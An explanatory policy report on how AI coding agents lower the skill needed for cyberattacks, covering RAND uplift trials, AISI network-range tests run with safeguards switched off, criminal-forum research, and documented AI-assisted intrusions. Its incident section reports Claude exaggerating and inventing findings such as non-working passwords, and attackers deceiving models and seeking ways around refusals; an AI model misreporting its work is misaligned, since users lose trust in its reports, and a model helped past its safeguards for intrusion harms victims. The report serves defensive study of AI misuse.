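# Policy responses to AI-enabled hacking by novices: access controls, patching mandates and their costs

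## How AI coding agents help novice attackers, and where policy can intervene

A novice attacker is a person without the skill to break into computer systems unaided. Until recently, what novices could do depended on the ready-made tools they could find. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at the research institute RAND found that attacks novices had failed to carry out in 2025 were now possible for anyone able to install a commercial coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps with little human help.

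AI companies have responded with identity checks, limited releases and misuse filters. Governments have moved to control the release of new models and to make organisations repair their software faster. These measures also burden people who don't want to attack anyone, such as security workers whose requests the filters block and hospital technicians who have to take a system down on a weekday to update it.

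### Chatbots and coding agents

When someone asks a chatbot to fix a broken program, it replies with instructions or code, which the person has to run, reporting any errors back to the chatbot. A coding agent does these steps itself. Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, published the explainer *What are coding agents?*, which describes a system that takes a goal in plain language, plans the work, edits files, runs commands and checks the results. The model issues a command, the software around it runs the command and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose the next command. *AI Coding Agent*, by the software engineer Addy Osmani, compares a chatbot to a friend who gives driving directions and an agent to a hired driver.

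Coding agents leave the user with much less to do. With common agents that run in a text window, the user describes a task and then generally approves or rejects each step, according to the programming site Real Python. Approving a command takes far less knowledge than writing one, and a user can do it without knowing what the command does.

Uplift is researchers' term for how much more a person can achieve at a task with AI than without it. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI was making it easier for novice criminals to gain access to systems and gather information. But chatbots turned out to provide little uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly insignificant gains in a RAND trial with 2025 models.

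*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives one likely reason. AI-written attack code often contains serious errors, and less skilled users often cannot recognise them. CSIS concluded that the main beneficiaries were groups in the middle of the skill range, who know enough to check the model's output. That was a fair reading of the evidence when it came out, but it predates RAND's June result, and the argument applies more strongly to chatbots than to agents. An agent runs its own code, reads the error and tries again, so although it still makes mistakes, the user no longer has to spot all of them.

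### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. The US standards agency NIST, quoted by the security centre CERT/CC, defines it as a "weakness in an information system, system security procedures, internal controls, or implementation" that somebody could exploit or trigger. By this definition, a database with no programming errors is still vulnerable if an employee has left it open to the public.

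An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability, though the lecture notes in Brooklyn College's *Information Security* use the word more loosely, for anything that removes or reduces one. Distinguishing removal from reduction is useful for policy. A step that reduces the danger but leaves the flaw in place, such as taking a system off the internet, is a mitigation.

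When a software maker learns of a flaw, it writes and publishes a patch, usually with a notice describing the problem. The flaw is then public knowledge, and attackers can use it against any organisation that runs the software but has not yet installed the patch.

Other flaws, called zero-days, have no patch yet, often because the vendor doesn't know about them. The NCSC said in a November 2024 release that zero-days had allowed attackers to go after higher-priority targets.

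### Why novices relied on old flaws and other people's tools

Finding a zero-day has traditionally meant understanding software better than the people who wrote it. Using a published flaw required much less skill, particularly once somebody else had written the exploit. The standard rankings of attackers are based on this difference. *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a 2013 report to the Pentagon from its outside advisers, the US Defense Science Board, sorted attackers into six tiers. Those at the bottom, the so-called script kiddies, used known exploits and took their code, delivery methods and plan of attack from others. Attackers one tier up could build their own tools, but still from publicly known vulnerabilities. Only attackers in higher tiers discovered new flaws. STIX's *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab 1.0*, a vocabulary that security teams use to exchange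 information about attackers, makes a similar distinction. Its low-skilled "practitioner" can operate public hacking tools but cannot write or alter them, while "innovators" discover most zero-days.

Novices could already buy ready-made attack tools in 2013, when the Defense Science Board put the price of a toolkit at between $40 and $4,000 and wrote that such kits allowed "almost anyone to exploit any known and uncorrected vulnerability". Coding agents mostly remove the dependence on a supplier. A toolkit contains only the exploits its maker chose to include, and a buyer who cannot alter the code cannot fix it when it fails. As Sperisen and colleagues point out, an unskilled attacker used to need malicious code from a better programmer even for known flaws, whereas an agent can write and run such code on demand.

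Known flaws are still common enough for this to matter. New Zealand's NCSC reported in 2025 that attackers were still targeting a vulnerability from 2018, and that late patching had contributed to a significant proportion of its high-impact incidents over five years. Skilled attackers also use simple methods when they work. The Defense Science Board recorded that the Pentagon's own test attackers invariably got into its networks using methods from the two lowest tiers. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported the British NCSC's finding that even state-linked hacks often exploited flaws whose patches were available but not installed. The agency's head, Richard Horne, said the danger arose because organisations had tolerated vulnerabilities for too long, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Martin added that,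 as of November 2026, experts had seen a surge in flaws found but no matching rise in flaws exploited.

The NCSC's 2024 release reported that a majority of the fifteen vulnerabilities attackers most routinely exploited in 2023 had begun as zero-days, up from fewer than half the year before. This is still largely consistent with novices using known flaws, since a flaw that one group first exploits in secret can later spread to many attackers. A bigger change is that AI models now find zero-days themselves. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that the company withheld that version from general release. Once ordinary users have such abilities, novices will no longer be limited to known flaws.

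### Dual use

Suppose a company that sells garden furniture asks a coding agent to check its own website for security problems. The agent reports that the shopping software is two years out of date and that a folder of customer addresses is open to the public. The company becomes safer by updating the software and closing the folder that same day.

The same report about the same website would be just as useful to a thief. Most security knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both defence and attack. The two cases differ in who owns the website, which the wording of the request can't establish. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that is hard to judge. The model usually has no way to check whether the code belongs to the person asking.

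Refusing all such requests would be simple, but it would also hinder defenders. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent two weeks using them to look for setup errors in its own cloud systems. A British government project called DROMOS began as a four-week pilot and moved into live government systems, where, according to Martin, it found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. A filter strict enough to stop every novice attacker would probably have blocked both projects.

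The NCSC believes that defenders keep a structural advantage because they own the systems and can change them, but it warns that they have to use that advantage. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but only defenders then have to fix them. Fixes still have to wait for testing and maintenance slots, and they depend on staff knowing that the server exists.

### The exposure window

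The exposure window is the time between an exploit becoming available and a given system being fixed. Two organisations running identical software can have very different windows if one fixes the flaw much later than the other.

In an invented case, a software maker publishes a patch on day 0 and a working exploit appears on day 2. A bank installs the patch on day 3 and a town council installs it on day 40. The exposure window, counted from the exploit's appearance to the patch's installation, is 3 − 2 = 1 day for the bank and 40 − 2 = 38 days for the council. If the bank had patched on day 1, its window would have been zero.

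A rough calculation shows how much the difference matters. Assume that attempts using this exploit reach each organisation at random, once every 20 days on average, and that any attempt on an unpatched system succeeds. The chance of at least one break-in is then 1 − e^(−window/20), or about 85% for the council and 5% for the bank. Suppose a policy keeps the exploit away from half of the attackers, so that attempts come every 40 days on average. The council's risk falls to about 61%, which is a real gain but far smaller than it would get from patching as quickly as the bank. Real attacks are not this regular, and the numbers only illustrate how the length of the window and the number of attackers combine.

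AI increases the number of people who can use an exploit and shortens the time until one exists. In May 2025, according to the technology news site DIGIT, the NCSC said that the gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. CSIS notes that attackers now start scanning for vulnerable systems within minutes of an announcement. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, from the trade site KBY Technologies, reported that by 1 December 2026 the NCSC was advising organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to patch within hours.

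Terms vary. The software company Red Hat uses the term "vulnerability window" for a period that starts when a flaw becomes public, whether or not an exploit exists. By that definition, the council's window would be 40 days. With a zero-day, the exposure window opens before a patch exists, and until one is available an organisation can only mitigate the risk. Installing a patch also does not remove an intruder who got in on day 10.

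### Four points of intervention

For a novice to do damage with a coding agent, he has to get hold of one, it has to do what he asks, and the target has to be vulnerable at that moment. Afterwards somebody may or may not catch him. Policy can act at each of these points:

1. Who gets the tool: identity checks, limited releases and government control over model releases belong here, as does trusted access, which gives verified users security capabilities that the company withholds from everyone else.
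2. What the tool will do: this is the place of misuse filters, automated checks (also called classifiers) that flag or block requests judged harmful, and of training that makes a model refuse them.
3. How long targets stay vulnerable: patching mandates work here, among them a three-day deadline for US federal agencies, together with mitigations for systems that nobody can patch in time.
4. What happens to offenders: companies can detect and ban abusive accounts, and governments can prosecute or impose sanctions.

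In practice, companies combine the first two. For example, under OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.5, verified defenders can use the model to review code and analyse malicious software, while OpenAI reserves a more specialised version for work such as authorised trial attacks. Both kinds of control depend on a company standing between the user and the model. Open-weight models lack that safeguard because anyone can download and run their files. OpenAI expects many providers to produce models with strong security skills, including open-weight models.

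Faster patching works against any attacker who depends on the flaw being patched, no matter which tool they use or where they got it. But the potential victims have to do the work. The British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by their insecure products. This would shift some of the burden to those companies, though its main effect would be to reduce the number of flaws in the first place.

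Punishing attackers requires identifying them, and CSIS argues that AI makes this harder. Code from a model lacks the personal habits by which analysts recognise a programmer, and fluent machine-written messages hide the attacker's native language. Indictments and sanctions rely on that kind of evidence. A novice who uses a commercial agent may be easier to trace than CSIS suggests, because the company that runs it has his account details and usually a payment record and a log of his requests. Investigators have none of these records if he runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

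## Experiments on what novices can do with AI

Much of the evidence on novices comes from one set of practice challenges, which researchers at RAND gave first to people and later to a coding agent. AISI, the British government's testing body for advanced models, commissioned the original study because industry reports showed that models were getting better at attack tasks, but not how much they helped non-experts.

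### The trial with chatbots

Aguirre and colleagues ran a randomised controlled trial between September 2025 and January 2026. They split 157 participants, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, into two groups of about 78 people, and let only one group use AI. Because the assignment was random, any difference in results too large to be luck must have come from the AI.

The participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete break-in on a practice system. The tasks covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Security trainers call this format "capture the flag" because players prove they succeeded by retrieving something hidden on the target. People in the AI group used leading chatbots of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.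 Participants had eight hours, according to Sperisen and colleagues.

Nearly all participants failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues describe their estimates of AI's effect on completing whole chains as generally statistically insignificant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them, and call the evidence for a larger effect on novices limited.

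A trial of this size can easily miss an 18-point gap. Suppose each group had 40 novices, and 12 finished the easiest chain without AI and 19 with it (these numbers are invented to give roughly the right gap). The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3.5 to 38.5 points, which includes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, RAND would have needed about 118 novices in each group. The trial therefore doesn't settle whether chatbots substantially helped novices with easy attacks. The result on the harder chains is firmer, because almost everyone in both groups failed, which leaves little room for a hidden benefit.

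Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and they think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than the same boost on every task. If they are right, chatbots led fewer beginners to give up early, and companies under attack would face opponents who keep trying for longer, even if they are no more skilled.

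Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were also not statistically significant. Comparing only the people who finished can bias the result, because AI access was assigned at random but finishing was not. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, they probably took longer than the rest and lowered the AI group's average speed, so the benefit to any one person could be larger than 2.2 times. Too few people finished for the figure to be reliable evidence of either a large or a small speedup.

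The chatbots also refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI (about 39 people). Of those, 40% (about 16 people, or roughly one in five AI users) had to follow up three or more times. Aguirre and colleagues found that the refusals made participants less efficient. The trial therefore measured what chatbots contributed with their safeguards working, and the uplift might have been higher without refusals.

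The people who met those refusals were taking part in research commissioned by a government body. A student on a security course would presumably be refused too, and OpenAI's identity checks for security work are one attempt to avoid refusing such users. The refusal figures do not show how many participants gave up because of a refusal, which would be the most useful thing to know about a safeguard.

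### The same challenges with a coding agent

Sperisen and colleagues then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, including those that almost everybody in the trial had failed. Model fees for the whole set were less than $20. The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened only when a process froze.

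RAND concluded from this evidence that novices can now carry out such attacks. The researchers also thought it reasonable to assume that unskilled attackers could break into many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Both models were on general sale. Public attention at the time was mostly on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted. RAND's result suggests that restricting the strongest model did not keep this level of ability from the public.

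After the trial, RAND replaced the chatbot with an agent and used newer models. Because it made both changes at once, the two studies cannot show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would take another experiment, such as one that gave novices the newer models as ordinary chatbots.

Some outside evidence on the models comes from AISI, which tracks the length of security task that AI can complete on its own with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. RAND dates the trial's chatbots to August 2025 and the abilities in its retest to April 2026. Over those eight months, the tasks would become about 2^(8/4.7),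 or 3.2, times longer at the faster rate and twice as long at the slower rate.

That is a big improvement, but it may not fully explain a move from almost universal failure to complete success. The switch to an agent probably mattered at least as much, because Claude Code ran the commands and dealt with the errors that novices in the trial had to handle themselves.

The retest had no control group, so it did not strictly measure uplift, and no novices took part. RAND's own researchers typed the prompts, and people who study attacks for a living may make sensible choices without noticing, such as recognising that a program has frozen rather than slowed down. The earlier participants worked on the same challenges, so they serve as a rough comparison. Nearly all of them failed the hard chains, and the agent later solved every one. The missing control group is therefore not a strong reason to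 doubt that something large had changed, but it does make it hard to say what share of real beginners would succeed.

The times and costs may also be slightly too low, because at least one run did not begin from a clean system. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved it time and money. They conclude that if an organisation only partly patches a system or only partly cleans up after a break-in, the next agent to arrive may complete the attack faster and more cheaply. It would also be harder to work out who had done what.

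A more serious limit is that nobody was monitoring the vulnerable targets. An attacker in a real company's network may set off an alarm, and someone can then cut off his access. An agent that tries many things quickly could be easier to notice than a patient human, but a test without defenders cannot show whether it is. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that AI may also be strengthening defenders, which tests of attack alone do not measure.

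Capture-the-flag challenges are also easier than attacking a company network. Opus 4.6 could solve every challenge in RAND's set. AISI had tested it on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended simulation of a corporate network, where it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in a full attack. The best model in that test, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts.

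### AISI's tests on simulated networks

AISI's "cyber ranges" are simulated networks that experts build from connected machines, services and vulnerabilities. The model starts with some access, so a range tests only what an attacker can do once inside. As of summer 2026, AISI's ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for triggering an alert.

After April, AISI made several harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. On 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

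Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the earlier tests, but the more important difference is that its designers planted no route to a full compromise. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the designer plants a flaw for the player to find, so a solution certainly exists. Zero Energy's designers instead modelled the likely threats and had the security design reviewed, as a careful company would, and the AI models found ways through that AISI had not intended. This is much closer to attacking a real network, where there is no guarantee that an opening exists.

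GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The sample is small, and a model that failed about one time in five would still succeed 12 times in a row roughly 7% of the time. But even such a model would be far ahead of anything AISI had tested in April, on a much harder target.

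AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in the versions the public uses. The 12 successes measure the model's capability. They do not show what a novice with an ordinary OpenAI account could get it to do. In RAND's trial, by contrast, the safeguards were on, and half of the AI users ran into them.

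Testing the models without filters blocking them shows what could happen if the filters failed, and so how much a government is relying on them. If a filter had blocked the model at the first step, AISI would have learned only that the filter worked that day. A complete failure of the filters would not have been enough to get an attacker through Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would have been enough with the Astra models, at least under the conditions of the test.

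Those conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the simulation and that a setup error gave the model a head start. It is hard to judge how much the error helped, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, which suggests that the network was still far from trivial.

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published the same day in response, describes AI progress as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the agency wanted organisations to reassess their resilience now. Acting before the capability reaches the public seems sensible, even though the test had no defenders and no safeguards. Organisations need a long time to replace old equipment or reorganise a network, and they can't count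 on every future developer to match OpenAI's filters.

### What criminals report on their own forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas, of the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, looked for signs of such help from agents among criminals. They searched CrimeBB, a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and mostly found disappointment with AI. A University of Edinburgh press release, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, summed up their advice to industry as "don't panic yet".

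CrimeBB goes back more than 15 years, so most of its 100 million posts have nothing to do with AI. The main analysis in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) used 97,895 discussion threads that matched AI-related search terms and began between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025. That period covers chatbots and early coding assistants but predates the models in RAND's retest. The press release, issued before a conference in June 2026, describes only that period. The researchers later added data up to 10 July 2026.

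In the main period, the researchers found that coding assistants mostly saved time for people who could already program. Beginners got little from them and preferred ready-made scripts. Several sellers advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime, but the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with them, and the makers of one well-known product admitted it was little more than an unrestricted version of ChatGPT. The researchers also found no credible account of a forum member using AI to discover a new vulnerability. Criminals had more success with AI in businesses that already ran on automation, such as social media bots, romance scams and junk websites built to attract advertising money.

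This is consistent with RAND's chatbot trial, which covered roughly the same period and also found that chatbots gave novices little benefit. People in one study worked on set tasks under observation, while those in the other were trying to make money, so the agreement between them adds some support to the finding.

The 2026 data is more mixed. From January, forum members widely adopted Claude for writing code, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry, so by the summer "struggling to adopt AI" no longer described them accurately. But they mainly used it for the ordinary programming that any online business needs, and Hughes and colleagues concluded that only people with existing skills were using it effectively. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others announced a finished project and then found they couldn't make money from it.

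The 2026 findings cover the period that matters most, but they rest on a small and lopsided sample. The researchers read 575 threads for that update, against 3,203 for the main study, and an AI classifier had picked out most of the 575. In the main study, they had found that threads chosen this way were misleading if taken alone, because they over-represented long discussions about AI coding. That bias would tend to exaggerate how widely criminals use AI, so it does not obviously undermine the finding that beginners were failing with it.

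Hughes and colleagues studied open forums and acknowledge that they cannot see closed groups or people who keep their methods to themselves. They argue that a real breakthrough would normally have produced a visible trade in tools and services, and they found none. This argument was strong while beginners depended on others for their tools. It may weaken as agents improve, because a novice whose agent writes what he needs has less reason to visit a forum. However, the researchers also found that many newcomers come for company and status, which an agent does not supply, as much as for knowledge.

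The forum findings and RAND's retest seem to conflict, because beginners on the forums failed with the same family of models that succeeded in the retest. Different tasks may partly explain this. A capture-the-flag challenge has a definite end, and the agent can tell when it has reached it, whereas the forum members were mostly trying to build software that would keep running and bring in customers. Hughes and colleagues also argue that technical skill was never the main obstacle in this kind of crime, because ready-made scripts were plentiful. The hard parts were administration, dealing with customers and turning stolen access into money. If so, agents could make break-ins much easier without a matching rise in profitable crime, though easier break-ins would still help attackers who only want to cause damage.

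The forum pattern already has real exceptions. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used coding agents to breach 14 companies. This case shows that novices can do this, but it is weak evidence of how many do.

In the forum study, members complained from late 2024 onwards that ways around the safeguards of mainstream chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally critical of AI companies, nonetheless conclude that safeguards add enough cost and difficulty to hold back crime on a large scale, though they do not stop a determined individual. Refusals also slowed people down in RAND's trial.

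### RAND's recommendations

Aguirre and colleagues ended their trial with seven recommendations, addressed to different groups:

- AI developers should avoid enabling new would-be attackers, while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities.
- Company security teams should keep patching known vulnerabilities and prepare for attackers who persist longer because they have AI.
- People who measure uplift should concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks.
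- Researchers should standardise their benchmarks for uplift in attacks, and build tools to collect and analyse the data.
- Researchers who evaluate models should make studies of people working with AI a standard part of security assessments.
- Policymakers and regulators should require developers to report how much uplift their models may provide.
- AI developers and the teams that track attackers should build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity.

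The first recommendation contains most of the difficulty in this area of policy. Because security skills are dual use, a developer can follow both halves of the advice only by controlling who uses the model or what it will do for them. The retest made the advice on patching more urgent. If an unskilled person with an agent can exploit a known vulnerability, an organisation can no longer assume that an old, unpatched server is safe because no competent attacker would bother with it.

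Most of the list concerns measurement, and RAND's own timetable shows that human trials can be too slow to keep up with new models. The trial ran until January 2026 and RAND published it on 28 May. The retest, which overturned its practical message, came out on 25 June. A developer required to report uplift from a similar trial would be describing models its customers had already replaced. Running an agent through the same challenges takes hours instead of months, but it does not show what a beginner could do with the agent's help. A workable reporting rule would probably need quick agent tests for every new model and occasional human trials to check what the quick results mean for real people.

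Sperisen and colleagues also say that future tests should include defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. They warn that such tests cost considerably more to build and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. The same model could look harmless against an expert team and dangerous against a small town's one-person IT department, so a regulator that wanted comparable figures would have to specify the defenders as well as the network.

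## Real attacks that used AI, and what detection caught

RAND and AISI tested models on undefended practice systems. Documented attacks involve real victims and defenders, but the record is selective because most detailed accounts come from AI companies, which see only the use of their own models and choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes its cases as the most notable the company had found and warns that they aren't typical misuse.

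### An extortionist with a coding agent

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic found that a criminal had been using Claude Code to steal data and demand money to keep it private. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

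The agent helped with the break-ins, sorted the stolen files, used the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Hughes and colleagues had argued from their forum study that turning stolen access into money was one of the hard parts of this kind of crime. The agent did some of that work, although Anthropic didn't report how much, if anything, the victims paid, only what the criminal demanded.

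The attacker was probably not a novice, since giving Claude Code a written guide to preferred methods suggests some experience. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that the work would otherwise have taken "maybe a team of sophisticated actors". The case is better evidence that AI lets one capable criminal do the work of several than that it lets beginners break into hospitals. The same report has a clearer example of dependence on AI, in which North Korean operatives held remote programming jobs under false pretences and appeared unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude.

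Anthropic later said it had discovered the extortion campaign in June 2025. It banned the accounts, shared technical details with partners and began building a classifier for this type of activity. By then the attacker had the data. An identity check might have helped earlier, because the attacker falsely claimed to be an authorised security tester. Patching would have closed some of the ways in, since the attacker searched for vulnerable equipment connected to the internet. It would not have stopped anyone logging in with a stolen password.

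### A state-sponsored group

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a well-resourced group sponsored by the Chinese state, so the attackers were not novices. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) lists about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

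Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. But Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. A novice would have more trouble doing that than a professional, the same weakness CSIS saw in AI-written attack code.

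The group lied to Claude about who it was and what the work was for, which kept it unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and informed victims and the authorities. The group also seems to have passed its access to the victims' networks to other teams for longer-term spying, and banning its Claude accounts would not have removed those teams.

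Monitoring therefore detected this campaign, but late. Identity checks would probably have hindered the attackers but not stopped them, since a government can give its spies false papers. Patching would have been a partial defence at best, because Claude was looking for flaws that the targets might not have known their systems had.

### A lone activist in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the state group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One of these attackers, a French-speaking political activist working alone, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets in the spring of 2026. These were European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and companies that supplied them with software. The activist took records of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications that included data about children. The activist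 also set up an anonymous service where people could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid AI account. Its traffic was mixed with that of the keys' real owners. Identity checks on new customers would not have caught this, because legitimate customers had opened the accounts.

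At least four of the victims' websites had a flaw that nobody had documented, so there was no patch to install. Website owners have long had to deal with flaws of that general kind, though, and Anthropic calls the attacks in its report familiar because they involved stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and services left open to the internet.

The hacking cases in the report all involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found none involving its more capable and more closely guarded Fable and Mythos models. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. This is some evidence that limits on the strongest models work, but attackers could still do serious damage without those models.

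### The rise since September 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Its warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns agent software designed for authorised security testing that attackers have used against real targets. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reported that some incidents caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for further activity. Eleven days earlier the FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one such product, whose targets since August included banks, government bodies and healthcare organisations.

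*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said none of the weaknesses were new and that the AI agents' tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little, partly because attackers can run them on open models or illegally resold accounts. They can find in minutes a mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency said that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

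Some of the rise may come from investigators getting better at recognising AI-enabled attacks. The NCSC also found that these agents are noisy and easy to detect, and investigators who know what to look for will attribute more incidents to AI. But at least one campaign that autumn was very large. Starting on 25 September, a single hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) put the cost of the AI at about $5,000.

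That is roughly $4 per attempt and $50 per success. About eleven in twelve attempts failed, which might discourage someone working by hand but matters little at that price. The targets were mostly online stores. According to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026), Reuters, which broke the story, could not determine whether the hacker had stolen any data.

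An outside researcher noticed this campaign and watched the Chinese-speaking hacker for a couple of weeks as the break-ins continued, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story. The agents ran on Claude and on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the campaign could have continued on DeepSeek's models if Anthropic alone had banned the hacker.

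### Attacks made from new patches

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reported the first known case of attackers using AI to turn new patches into attacks with no human involved. Their system took patches for popular web applications, then wrote and launched exploits for the flaws they fixed. Two months earlier, the Google group had not seen any fully automatic attack system in real use, according to Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026).

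Google's analysts found the system on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The server also held data stolen from victims, but this does not prove the automated system stole it. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Some comments in the system's settings were in Russian.

The operator's skill is hard to judge. Leaving the server open was a basic mistake. One comment was an instruction to enter the account keys "right here, not in the chat", which reads like a note from an AI assistant to its user. If an assistant wrote it, the operator may have known much less than the system's abilities suggest.

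The system used several leading commercial models as well as models running locally, so an AI company could have cut off only part of it. Patching would have worked against all of it, provided the victims installed each patch before the system had an exploit ready. They might have only days to do so, judging by a case Riley describes. After PaperCut, a maker of print-management software, disclosed two flaws, researchers used AI to write working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign that probably also used AI-written exploits hit hundreds of organisations. An organisation that had fixed the flaws by the third day would have avoided that campaign, although other attackers had already used them as zero-days in late August.

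Google's figures suggest that attackers are using new flaws more often. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reported that disclosures and exploits had nearly doubled between January and August 2026, and that Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025. Other experts said that November that exploitation had not risen in line with discovery, which is hard to reconcile with Google's figures. Exploits may be a poor measure of attacks, since Google also described a large number of AI-written exploits that don't work.

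### Novices and faster experts

None of these hacking campaigns was clearly the work of a novice. The best-documented novice is still the low-skilled attacker who used coding agents to breach 14 companies. Other attackers fall between novice and expert. Anthropic traced attacks on about fifty organisations to a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, one of them a former intern at a security company. The students had training but presumably little experience, and they were part of an operation that looked for unknown flaws around the clock.

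Anthropic's investigators say they can no longer tell who is behind an attack from how sophisticated it is. This makes it harder to judge from incident reports whether a policy aimed at novices is working. A beginner may give up when a model refuses a request, leaving no incident to report, while a skilled attacker can switch to another model or steal someone's account. Published cases will therefore consist almost entirely of people whom access controls failed to stop, so they are weak evidence that such controls are useless.

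These cases are better evidence of what access controls miss. A government would have done little about the Chinese state group if it had dealt only with novices, and would have missed the activist if it had concentrated on known spying organisations.

### Monitoring and account bans

AI companies monitor their services with classifiers that look for signs of an attack in customers' requests and the model's behavior. Investigators examine suspicious accounts, ban those they judge abusive and look for others linked to them. They may also warn the victims and use the case to improve the classifiers. Google also disables accounts tied to misuse (Google, 2026), and SecurityBrief US reported that the company applied what it learned from these cases to its safety systems.

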